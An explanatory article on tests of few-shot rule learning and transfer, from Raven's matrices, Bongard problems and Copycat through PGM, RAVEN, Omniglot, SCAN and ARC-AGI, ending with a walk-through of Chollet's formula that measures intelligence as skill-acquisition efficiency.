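# Benchmarks of transfer, adaptation and few-shot rule learning as tests of progress toward general intelligence

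## What the tests measure and the terms they use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most benchmarks measure whether a system can already do something, such as translate a sentence or repair software, but a smaller group measures whether it can learn something new. The test-taker sees a few worked examples of an unfamiliar rule, or spends a short time in an unfamiliar environment, and must then apply what it has learned to a new case. The best known are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which appeared between 2019 and 2026. Researchers and companies cite scores on them as evidence of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human ability.

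### Having a skill and acquiring one

In a simple example of few-shot rule learning, a solver sees "ABA" and "CDC" and must complete "EF_". The answer is E, because the third letter repeats the first.

Two programs could both answer E to a puzzle that gives two example strings and asks for the missing third letter of a new one. The first program uses a table that lists the correct third letter for all 650 ordered pairs of different letters. The second compares the examples, finds that the first and third places match in both, and copies the first letter of the new string. Both programs score 100% on letter puzzles, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Given "7 2 _", the first program finds no entry in its table, while the second answers 7. The first has a skill because somebody wrote out the table in advance, whereas the second can acquire a skill by comparing examples.

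The AI researcher François Chollet built the first ARC test on the distinction between skill and intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treated skill as merely the output of intelligence and argued that unlimited data or built-in knowledge can produce skill in a system that generalises poorly. The idea appeared earlier in psychology. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes H. Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and gives the example of schools, where people more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot.

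### Relational rules and surface patterns

The comparing program used a relational rule, which describes how things relate to one another (same, inside, next after, mirror of), whatever the things are. "The third item is the same as the first" doesn't depend on particular letters, so it also applies to numerals, words or coloured squares. A surface pattern is tied to the particular items. From "ABA" and "CDC", for instance, a solver could simply learn that A and C go on the outside and B and D go in the middle.

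The examples also fit another rule, in which the last letter comes just before the middle one in the alphabet, as A comes before B and C before D. This rule is also a relation, but it needs symbols that have an order. It too gives E for "E F _", so the original puzzle is a weak test, because a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. Other symbols make the two rules give different results. For "K T _", the copying rule gives K and the alphabet rule gives S, while for "moon chair _" the copying rule gives "moon" and the alphabet rule doesn't apply.

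Lengthening the string exposes a different problem, which is that short examples can fit more than one rule. "ABA" and "CDC" fit both the rule that each symbol matches the one two places back and the rule that the string reads the same in both directions. With five places, the rules can produce different strings, such as "GHGHG" for the first and "GHIHG" for the second. The example "JKLKJ" fits only the second rule, so it shows which rule the puzzle-maker had in mind and makes "H G" the obvious completion of "G H I _ _". Few-shot puzzles always carry some of this ambiguity. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) concede that the "intended" solution to a problem lies in the eye of the beholder, although people often have clear expectations about it.

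Psychologists used ABA strings before AI researchers did. Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, reported that babies who had heard syllables in one such pattern could recognise it in new ones. That result is now in serious doubt. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. The puzzle is still useful for testing machines.

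### Transfer, few-shot learning and contextual adaptation

Transfer means applying what was learned in one setting to a different one. Going from "ABA" to "7 2 7" is a short transfer. Going from letters to a row of shapes on a grid is longer, because the solver must first decide what counts as an item.

Few-shot learning is learning from a handful of examples, such as the two in the puzzle above. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, set out the usual terms for language models. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction and no examples, "one-shot" means it gets a single example, and "few-shot" means it gets as many as fit into its input, which for GPT-3 was typically 10 to 100.

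Contextual adaptation means changing behaviour to fit the rules found in the present examples or environment. If "ABB" and "CDD" come before "E F _", the right answer becomes F. The question is the same as before, so a system that always applies the same rule must fail one version or the other. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the rule switches partway through and the early examples, though correct when they appeared, become misleading. The model sees up to 20 points from a linear function and then up to 20 from a quadratic one, or the reverse, and must predict another value of the second function. The researchers drew new functions for each of 1,000 trials per combination, so the model had to infer them from the examples, and measured the size of its error after the switch.

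### Same-source and out-of-distribution tests

In ordinary machine learning, researchers collect data, split it at random, train a system on one part and test it on the other. The test items are new to the system, but they come from the same source as the training items. Statisticians call such a test in-distribution. It detects when a system has memorised individual items, because those items do not come up again, but not when it has memorised a pattern running through the whole source.

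In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test from the same source could have shown which one the network had learned. The same problem occurs naturally in photographs. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail on a cow on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in their training pictures.

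A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using the rule the test was meant to measure. Out-of-distribution tests are used to detect shortcuts, with items that differ systematically from the training items. For example, if a network is trained to tell stars from moons, testing it on shapes of random size would reveal whether it counts white pixels, but not whether it relies on position. Passing an out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that would fail on its items.

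In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on the ABA puzzle. They trained networks from scratch on strings that followed either ABA or ABB. In the most lopsided condition, half of the symbols appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so the third symbol alone was enough to identify the rule, without any comparison between symbols. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, these networks scored near the maximum on new strings from the same source but failed when the researchers swapped the two groups of symbols. Networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed the swapped test, even though each symbol had appeared in only one role during training. The variety of the training data made the difference, including in a plain network without the attention mechanism that modern language models rely on.

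Li and Webb also looked inside networks trained on small vocabularies without any such bias. These networks first reached high accuracy by relying on statistical patterns, and came to rely on an internal representation of the roles A and B only after much longer training. A same-source score would have shown almost none of this change.

Large commercial models have trained on so much text that it is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets around this by training a model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adding some. Test-makers can't control what a finished commercial model was trained on, so they write new tasks and keep them hidden. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that Chollet co-founded in 2024 and that runs the ARC-AGI tests, publishes some tasks for practice. It keeps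 a "semi-private" set for testing models through their makers' interfaces, with some risk of leakage, and reserves a fully private set for competitions. Secrecy protects against memorised answers but does less to prevent shortcuts that work on both the public and hidden tasks.

### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. The model can still pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after "ABA, CDC, EF" the best prediction is E, and a model that predicts E has in effect followed the rule that the third letter repeats the first. Because the weights don't change, the model doesn't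 carry what it picked up over to the next prompt.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model doing this learns a new task or recognises one it saw in training. This is the central uncertainty in tests of rule learning, and behaviour alone often cannot resolve it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) addressed it by studying a model's internal workings in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the language model Llama3-70B two complete ABA or ABB strings and an incomplete third, all built from randomly chosen tokens so that associations between particular words could not help. The model completed 95% of the unfinished strings correctly.

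They found three steps. Early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark each token with its role, so that "ABA" and "CDC" come out alike. Middle layers predict which role comes next. Later layers look up the token that holds this role in the unfinished string, here E. When the researchers disabled the components responsible for any one of these steps, the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero. The roles were not perfectly abstract, since they retained traces of the individual tokens. These results are good evidence that a language model can apply at least a very simple relational rule to arbitrary symbols. How in-context learning works in general is much less clear. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the mechanisms largely unknown and offer a partial account in which the examples have the same effect as a small temporary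 change to the network's weights.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On the ABA puzzle, it might write that the first and third letters match in both examples, try this on "E F", and then answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) distinguishes examples in the prompt, which change the task, from written-out steps, which change the computation. Developers often let users set how long a model reasons, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same model at several settings, showing both cost and score. The gains typically flatten out as reasoning time grows.

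A harness is the software that gives a model its observations, keeps its memory between requests, and passes on its actions. A one-shot puzzle hardly needs one, but a game of several hundred moves does, because the harness determines what information the model still has at move 200. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a test of an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, therefore measures the model and the harness together. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model's best score is 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

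### Artificial general intelligence

AGI commonly means an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Definitions differ on what should count as evidence of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes, among others, definitions based on performance, on psychometrics (the measurement of human mental abilities) and on how efficiently a system acquires skill. ARC Prize takes the last approach, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

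The main tests of rule learning, by date:

- **1938:** Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test in which the solver picks the missing piece of a visual pattern.
- **1967:** Bongard problems, in which the solver finds the rule that separates six drawings from six others.
- **1980s:** letter-string analogies, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?"
- **2019:** ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers from a few pairs of coloured grids how to turn one grid into another.
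- **2025:** ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles in the same format.
- **2026:** ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, whose rules the player discovers by acting. The programmer Simon Willison dates its release to March.

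## Tests of relational rules before 2019

Tests that require finding a hidden rule are much older than ARC-AGI. Psychologists first wrote them for people, and AI researchers later produced large versions for training and testing neural networks. Several of those networks reached high scores without finding the rules. Whether they could do so depended largely on how the test-maker divided the items between training and testing (the split) and whether the solver had to pick an answer from a list or produce its own.

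### Raven's matrices and Bongard's drawings

The British psychologist John C. Raven designed his matrices in the 1930s for a study of how heredity and environment contribute to intellectual disability. He had to test parents and children of all ages, some of whom couldn't read, in homes, schools and noisy workplaces, so he needed a short test without words. According to Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, the version he published in 1938 has 60 items in five sets, and the items get harder within each set and from one set to the next. The test became a standard measure of general intelligence because its scores correlate strongly with those on other intelligence tests.

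In a typical item, the solver sees a 3×3 grid with an empty cell at the bottom right and picks the missing picture from eight choices. A simple item might look like this:

- **Row 1:** white circle, grey square, black triangle
- **Row 2:** white square, grey triangle, black circle
- **Row 3:** white triangle, grey circle, ?

The first row has a circle, a square and a triangle, and the second row has the same three shapes in a different order. The third row already has a triangle and a circle, so the missing shape is a square. The shading follows a separate rule, going from white to grey to black across each row, so the answer is a black square. Psychologists call the rule for the shapes "distribution of three", and it works equally well with three flags or three faces. A 1990 analysis found only five kinds of rule in the advanced version of Raven's test, including the shape rule and steady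 progressions like the shading.

In 1967, the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 problems without answer choices in the appendix to a book on pattern recognition, as a challenge for computer vision. Each problem has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state what distinguishes the two groups.

Suppose the rule is that the small shape is inside the large one in every drawing on the left and outside it in every drawing on the right. The first drawing on the left shows a small circle inside a large triangle, and the first on the right shows a small triangle beside a large circle. From these two drawings alone, the rule could be that the large shape on the left is a triangle, but the second drawing on the left shows a small square inside a large oval. Size doesn't distinguish the two sides, because all twelve drawings contain one large and one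 small shape.

Solvers of a Bongard problem state the rule in their own words, so they can't find it by eliminating wrong answers. But someone has to judge whether their wording is right, which makes the problems harder to mark automatically. More than one rule may fit the drawings, and the solver has to guess which one the designer meant. Douglas Hofstadter made the problems famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and researchers were still publishing tests of AI models on them in 2026.

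### Letter strings and Copycat

Hofstadter also invented puzzles that use letters instead of pictures. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But ijd also fits if the rule is to replace the last letter with d, and ijk fits if the rule is to replace every c with d. *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) reported on Copycat, a program that solves such puzzles.

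Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, followed the program through a harder case, in which abc changes to abd and mrrjjj must change in the same way. Applying the rule literally gives mrrjjk, which breaks up the three j's. Treating the j's as a unit gives mrrkkk, the usual answer. However, a, b and c are consecutive in the alphabet, and m, r and j are not. The sequence in mrrjjj is in the lengths of its groups, 1, 2 and 3. Increasing the last length by one, as c changed to d, gives mrrjjjj.

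Copycat builds its answers through many small procedures that search, partly at random, for links and groups among the letters. A network of concepts, such as "successor", "group" and "opposite", makes some searches more likely than others. After finding a link between neighbouring letters in abc, for example, the program starts searching for similar links elsewhere. A number called the temperature is higher when the program has found less structure, and a higher temperature makes its next steps more random. In 1,000 runs, Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj 42 times. The average final temperature was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj, so the program had typically found more structure in the strings when it gave the rarer answer.

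Copycat didn't learn any of its concepts. Its designers built in the alphabet, the concept network and the assumption that exactly one letter changes in the example, and the program started every puzzle from the same state. The results are therefore evidence for a theory of how people shift between descriptions, but provide little evidence about whether a machine can learn a new kind of rule. Mitchell herself wrote that the approach had not yet been shown to work in situations that need a much larger stock of concepts. Since 2023, researchers have again used letter strings, this time to test language models.

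### Generated matrices and the choice of split

Neural networks typically need far more than 60 items to train on. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) wrote a program that generates matrices in Raven's format. Their dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), has 1.2 million training items and 200,000 test items. The program builds each matrix from one to four triples, each consisting of a relation, an object type and an attribute. For example, the triple "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along the rows or columns. There are 29 possible triples. Because the researchers knew which ones each matrix contained, they could control exactly how the test items differed from the training items.

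In the ordinary "neutral" split, the training and test sets use the same triples and the same range of values. The best network, the Wild Relation Network, scored 62.6% on this split, compared with 42.0% for a standard image-recognition network and 12.5% for guessing. The Wild Relation Network puts each of the eight choices into the empty cell in turn, compares every pair of pictures in the completed matrix, and combines the comparisons into a score for that choice. It then picks the choice with the highest score.

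In the extrapolation split, the rules stay the same, but the network trains only on the lower half of the range of colours and sizes and is tested on the upper half, where it scored 17.2%. Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across splits, because the items differ in difficulty. A better measure is how far each test score falls below the network's score on new items that resemble the training items.

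| What is new in the test | Score on items like the training items | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral split) | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Colours and sizes between the trained values | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| New pairings of familiar triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Triples absent from training | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Colours and sizes above the trained range (extrapolation) | 69.3% | 17.2% |

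The network could partly recombine what it knew. It had no success with rules about the colour of shapes, although its training had included the same kinds of rule applied to the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who could do one would almost certainly manage the other. The extrapolation result is harder to interpret, because the network may have failed through being unable to process shades and sizes outside its training range. In that case, the score is weak evidence of whether it had learned the rule.

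Training the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each matrix, as well as solve it, raised its score to 76.9% on the neutral split but lowered it to 15.5% on the extrapolation split. Improvement on the neutral split therefore did not predict improvement on extrapolation.

Barrett and colleagues gave no formal human score because they thought it misleading to compare unpractised people with networks trained on the task. In informal trials, people very experienced with such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often struggled. Yang and Kunda argue that this pattern suggests the task tests learned skill more than reasoning about something unfamiliar. They say that by 2023 some models did well on generated matrices that people find very hard, but only after large-scale training on a narrow class of puzzles, whereas people handle the full range of Raven's puzzles with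 little or no training.

### Finding the answer without the question

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, another generated dataset, with seven layouts for the shapes in each cell. Its answer choices had a flaw, which Yang and Kunda explain in detail. The program made each of the seven wrong answers by changing a single attribute of the right one. This seemed a good way to make the solver find every rule, because missing one would leave several possible answers.

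The black square from the earlier example shows what went wrong. Let it be of medium size, and let the eight choices be:

- a medium black square
- a medium black circle, triangle and pentagon
- a medium white square and a medium grey square
- a small black square and a large black square

Five of the eight answer choices are squares, six are black and six are medium-sized. Taking the most common value of each attribute gives a medium black square, which is the correct answer, so a solver can find it without looking at the matrix.

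Hu and colleagues and Benny and colleagues independently discovered the problem in 2021. Neural networks given only the answer choices scored from 70% to over 90%, and some did better this way than with the whole puzzle. A model could therefore score high on the original RAVEN without having learned anything about matrices. PGM had a milder form of the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues had run the check themselves and found that a network given only the choices scored 22.4%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

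Hu and colleagues repaired the dataset by keeping the matrices and replacing the choices. In their version, I-RAVEN, three attributes each have a correct and an incorrect value, and the choices are all eight combinations. In the example, the choices could combine square or circle, black or grey, and medium or small. Each value appears four times, so counting no longer helps. Benny and colleagues built their choices one at a time, altering one attribute of a randomly picked choice already on the list. With either repair, networks that saw only the choices scored below 20%. Yang and Kunda prefer I-RAVEN because, under the other method, the right answer still tends to resemble more of the other choices than a wrong answer does, and a model could learn to exploit this over many puzzles.

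### Handwritten characters seen once

The Omniglot dataset shows how researchers can make a test easier after its release. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published it in 2015 to study learning from a single example. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In the best-known task, the solver sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet. The task involves learning a new concept more than a relational rule, but it raises the same question of how much prior training a system needs.

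*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the benchmark's first three years. People made errors on at most 4.5% of the original items. The researchers' own program, which represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it, made errors on 3.3%, and a simple neural network on 13.5%. Unlike the network, the program had the advantage of built-in assumptions about how pen strokes combine and of training on recordings of people drawing as well as on finished images.

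Later researchers mostly used a different version of the task. They took the choices from different alphabets, which makes the characters easier to tell apart, and added rotated copies of the training characters, so that networks trained on 4,800 characters instead of 964. The prototypical network, a well-known method, had an error rate of 4.0% on this version. When Lake and colleagues tested it on the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, about the same as the simple network from 2015. With only five alphabets for training, which they considered closer to a person's experience, its error rate rose to about 30%, while their own program's stayed near 4%.

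Omniglot's creators set four tasks besides recognition, such as drawing new examples of a character and inventing new characters for an alphabet, and wanted a single system to do all five. Most researchers worked only on recognition.

Researchers reached different conclusions about whether the problem was solved because they used different versions of it. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), Omniglot's creators argued that the challenge remained unsolved because deep learning had not reached human level on the original task without heavy use of altered training images. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) considered Omniglot nearly exhausted because recent methods performed almost perfectly on it, and they built a harder replacement.

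### New combinations of known words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how much a score can depend on the way the data are split between training and testing. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The commands use only 13 words and the sequences only six actions, and anyone who knows the words can work out what every command means.

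The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Most of the test commands closely resembled training commands, and training on even 4% of the commands gave a score of about 93%.

In one split, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". They were then tested on commands such as "jump twice", and the best network scored 1.2%. In another split, the networks trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and were tested on commands needing between 24 and 48. The best score was 20.8%.

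The "jump" test may not have been fair. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the networks may have had no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could see how it combines. With eight longer "jump" commands added to the training set, the best network scored 38.3%, and with 32 it scored 88.4%, though a learner that had worked out what "twice" means would not have needed that many.

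*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-ups. In one, recurrent networks again failed to generalise systematically when tested on new phrases made of familiar words, such as "jump around right". In the other, convolutional networks did better, but their errors showed no pattern suggesting that they had learned the rules.

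### Practice at learning new words

Six years later, Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), they trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a long series of small tasks. They kept changing what the words meant, so "jump" could stand for different actions in different tasks. Each task came with a few examples, and the network had to work out the current meanings from them to answer correctly. This training is called meta-learning because the network practises learning itself.

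A transformer failed on 99.27% of the "jump" commands with ordinary training, and meta-learning cut the error rate to 0.22%. Meta-learning did not help with commands that need longer sequences of actions than those in training, and the error rate on these commands was 100%.

Lake and Baroni also compared a network with people on a new set of invented words. In one version, "dax" stood for a red circle and "wif" for a green one, while "blicket" placed between two words produced an ABA pattern, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, 25 people followed the rules correctly in 80.7% of cases, and the network averaged 82.4%. This similarity is less striking because the researchers had deliberately included typical human mistakes in the network's training, at about the rate people made them. The network's average was for answers sampled at random from its predictions,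 and its most probable answers were all correct.

The network had practised on 100,000 generated tasks of this kind, each with its own set of rules. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the items in it are new. It doesn't by itself enable a standard network to handle an unfamiliar type of task. The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar test items therefore also applies to whole tasks.

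### Same, different and matching relations

The simplest relational rule is that two things are the same. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) tested whether networks could learn this rule from very few objects. They trained networks on some of a set of 100 character images and tested them on the rest. One task was to say whether two images were the same. In another, called relational match-to-sample, the network saw a pair of images and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relation. For example, if the first pair were two identical stars, the right choice would be two identical moons rather than a moon and a sun.

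A shortcut had also misled psychologists who gave the matching task to animals. Some animals appeared to succeed when each display contained many objects. But a large array of identical objects looks more uniform than an array of different ones, so an animal could match the displays by their overall variety without comparing any two objects. Webb and colleagues removed that cue by using pairs, and wrote that only humans seem able to do this version with new objects.

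They also tested the networks on a distribution-of-three task and a picture version of the ABA puzzle. Their own network scored at least 95% on unseen images in all four tasks, even when it trained on only two images for the same/different task. Several other networks, including a transformer, worked on new images in some easier conditions, but none did when training included the fewest images.

The successful network stores each image in a memory beside a label. When a new image arrives, the memory compares it with the stored ones and passes only the label of any match to the part of the network that learns the rule. In an ABA sequence, the labels show that the third item matches the first but not what either looks like, so the learned rule carries over to any image. The high score is partly a result of the designers building this comparison into the memory.

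Networks later turned out not to need such a memory for at least the simplest rules. The ordinary networks in Li and Webb's experiments applied the ABA rule without one, as did the language model that Yang and colleagues studied.

Most of the machine-learning tests from this period are now little use for ranking leading AI models. Omniglot, SCAN and the program that generates RAVEN have been public for years, so a large model may have been trained on their items, which would make a good score hard to interpret. The tests are still useful for experiments on small networks, where researchers control all the training data. Chollet's ARC-AGI-1, which appeared in the same year as RAVEN, required the solver to produce a whole grid instead of choosing from a set of answers.

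## Chollet's 2019 argument that skill is not intelligence

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in the last part of *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the paper is about what AI researchers should measure. He wrote that they had inherited two ideas of intelligence, from the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. In 1968, Minsky described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in a human. McCarthy wanted machines to manage tasks that they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Most benchmarks followed Minsky's idea, but Chollet
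 preferred McCarthy's, and his argument starts with chess.

### How developers buy skill

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted that human chess players use reasoning, search, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a program would need the same abilities to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of these abilities. Researchers learned little about human thought from it, and what they learned about building a chess program applied only to similar board games.

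Chess involves general abilities in people because they have to learn it. We can therefore infer that a strong human player could acquire other skills. This inference fails for a machine that got its skill in another way, and Chollet describes two such ways.

One way a system can gain skill without intelligence is through priors, the knowledge it has before it starts on a task. A programmer can work out how to solve one type of IQ question and write the method as code. The program then answers such questions well, but Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because the programmer did the thinking.

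The other way is through training data. A program could store every situation it meets together with the right action, and treat each new situation like the nearest stored one. It would hardly generalise, and more data wouldn't make it generalise any better. But it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited play.

OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win within days. As far as Chollet knew in 2019, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had not been used for anything outside board games.

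Chollet argues that a high score on a task shows that the system's built-in knowledge and training data were enough for that task, but not how the system would cope with a different one. He claims that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many different new things. He doesn't conclude that trained systems can't be intelligent, and he accepts skill as the right measure when people only want the task done.

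The writer Pamela McCorduck made the familiar complaint that whenever a program succeeds at something, critics say "that's not thinking." Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence was in the researchers who made the program.

Others had made parts of this argument before Chollet. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observed that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, rejected both chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of progress in AI. Chollet added a formula that measures a system's skill relative to the knowledge and data that went into it.

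### Levels of generalisation

To generalise is to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes levels by how large the difference is:

- No generalisation: a program plays noughts and crosses after working through every possible position, so nothing can surprise it.
- Local generalisation: a classifier tells cats from dogs in new photographs from a familiar source. Same-source tests measure this level.
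- Broad generalisation: a system handles a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee. An example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation: a system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other animals.

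Chollet also considers a universal level, covering every task that anyone could tackle in the universe, but rejects it as a goal because people don't reach it. For example, given a few points on a map, people quickly find a route that is close to the shortest, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

An engineer who has seen a test's questions can build the answers into a program, which will then answer them correctly even though they were never in its training data. Chollet therefore asks for "developer-aware generalization", meaning success in situations that are new to both the system and the people who built it.

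Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't make it a test of adaptation to unfamiliar tasks if developers know all of them in advance, as they did with GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. New levels of a known video game don't test this either, and if the level generator is public, developers can produce as much practice material as they like.

### The formula

Chollet's measure uses algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros contain very little information, because a short loop can print them. For a record of a trillion coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than the record itself.

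Chollet writes H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces the string s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given t as input, so it is small if t already contains most of the information needed to produce s. Programs are strings too, so the same notation can express how much one program helps in writing another.

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. When a neural network learns a game, for example, the training procedure is part of the learning system and the trained network is the skill program. At each training step, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the learning system uses the feedback to update itself. The sequence of these steps is the curriculum. After training, a fixed skill program is tested on new situations, and its skill is its average total score.

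The evaluator sets the skill level that counts as solving the task. The shortest program that reaches that level, called "the solution" below, is the standard for measuring three quantities.

**Priors (P)** are the part of the solution that the system has at the start:

P = [H(solution) − H(solution | starting system)] ÷ H(solution)

Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task barely affects P, so a system can know a great deal without a penalty.

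**Experience (E)** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. At each step, the formula compares how much of the solution is missing before the new data arrive with how much would be missing if the system made perfect use of them:

E = sum over steps of [H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, new data)] ÷ H(solution)

Repeating a lesson adds to a system's experience only if the system has not already absorbed it, so each repetition counts again for a slow learner.

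**Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the part of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that does best on the training situations:

GD = H(solution | best training program, starting system) ÷ H(solution)

Chollet describes this as the fraction that the training program explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, which is also what the rest of his discussion requires.

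Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both is "true if greater than zero". The test point, −0.1, should be labelled "true", so this program fails. A longer program that stores both training points and gives a new point the label of the nearer one succeeds. If the shortest program had also passed the test, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero.

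The last ingredient is the scope, which is the set of tasks that the system can learn and on which the person measuring places some value. The full measure is:

Intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [value × skill threshold × sum over successful curricula of (probability of the curriculum × GD ÷ (P + E))]

A system that reaches the threshold in only some of its training runs scores lower, because the probabilities of its successful curricula add up to less than one. A second version of the measure replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach. Neither version includes computing time, energy or the risks of learning by trial and error, though Chollet suggests that others could add them.

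### Three systems with equal skill

Suppose the scope contains one task with a value of 1, a skill threshold of 1 and a solution 100 bits long. Three systems learn the task, and all reach the threshold every time.

The quick learner starts with 20 of the 100 bits, so P is 0.2. It learns the other 80 bits from a single batch of examples, so E is 0.8. The shortest program that fits the examples lacks 40 bits that the test requires, so GD is 0.4. The learner's intelligence on this task is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4.

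The slow learner starts with the same knowledge but absorbs only 20 bits each time it sees the batch, so it needs four passes. The batch contains 80 bits that are new to it on the first pass, then 60, 40 and 20. These add up to 200 bits, so E is 2.0.

The developers of the pre-programmed system wrote 90 of the 100 bits into it. The system gets the other 10 from the examples, and the shortest program that fits the examples leaves out 5 bits.

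| System | Skill | P | E | GD | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Pre-programmed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A skill benchmark would rank all three equally. The slow learner scores lower than the quick one because its denominator, P + E, is larger. But P + E is 1 for both the quick learner and the pre-programmed system, because each of the 100 bits came either from the developers or from the examples. Their scores differ only because of GD, which can't exceed 1 − P because whatever the starting system contains can't also be missing from it. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the score mainly by making the task less new, and a system that starts with the whole solution scores zero however well it performs.

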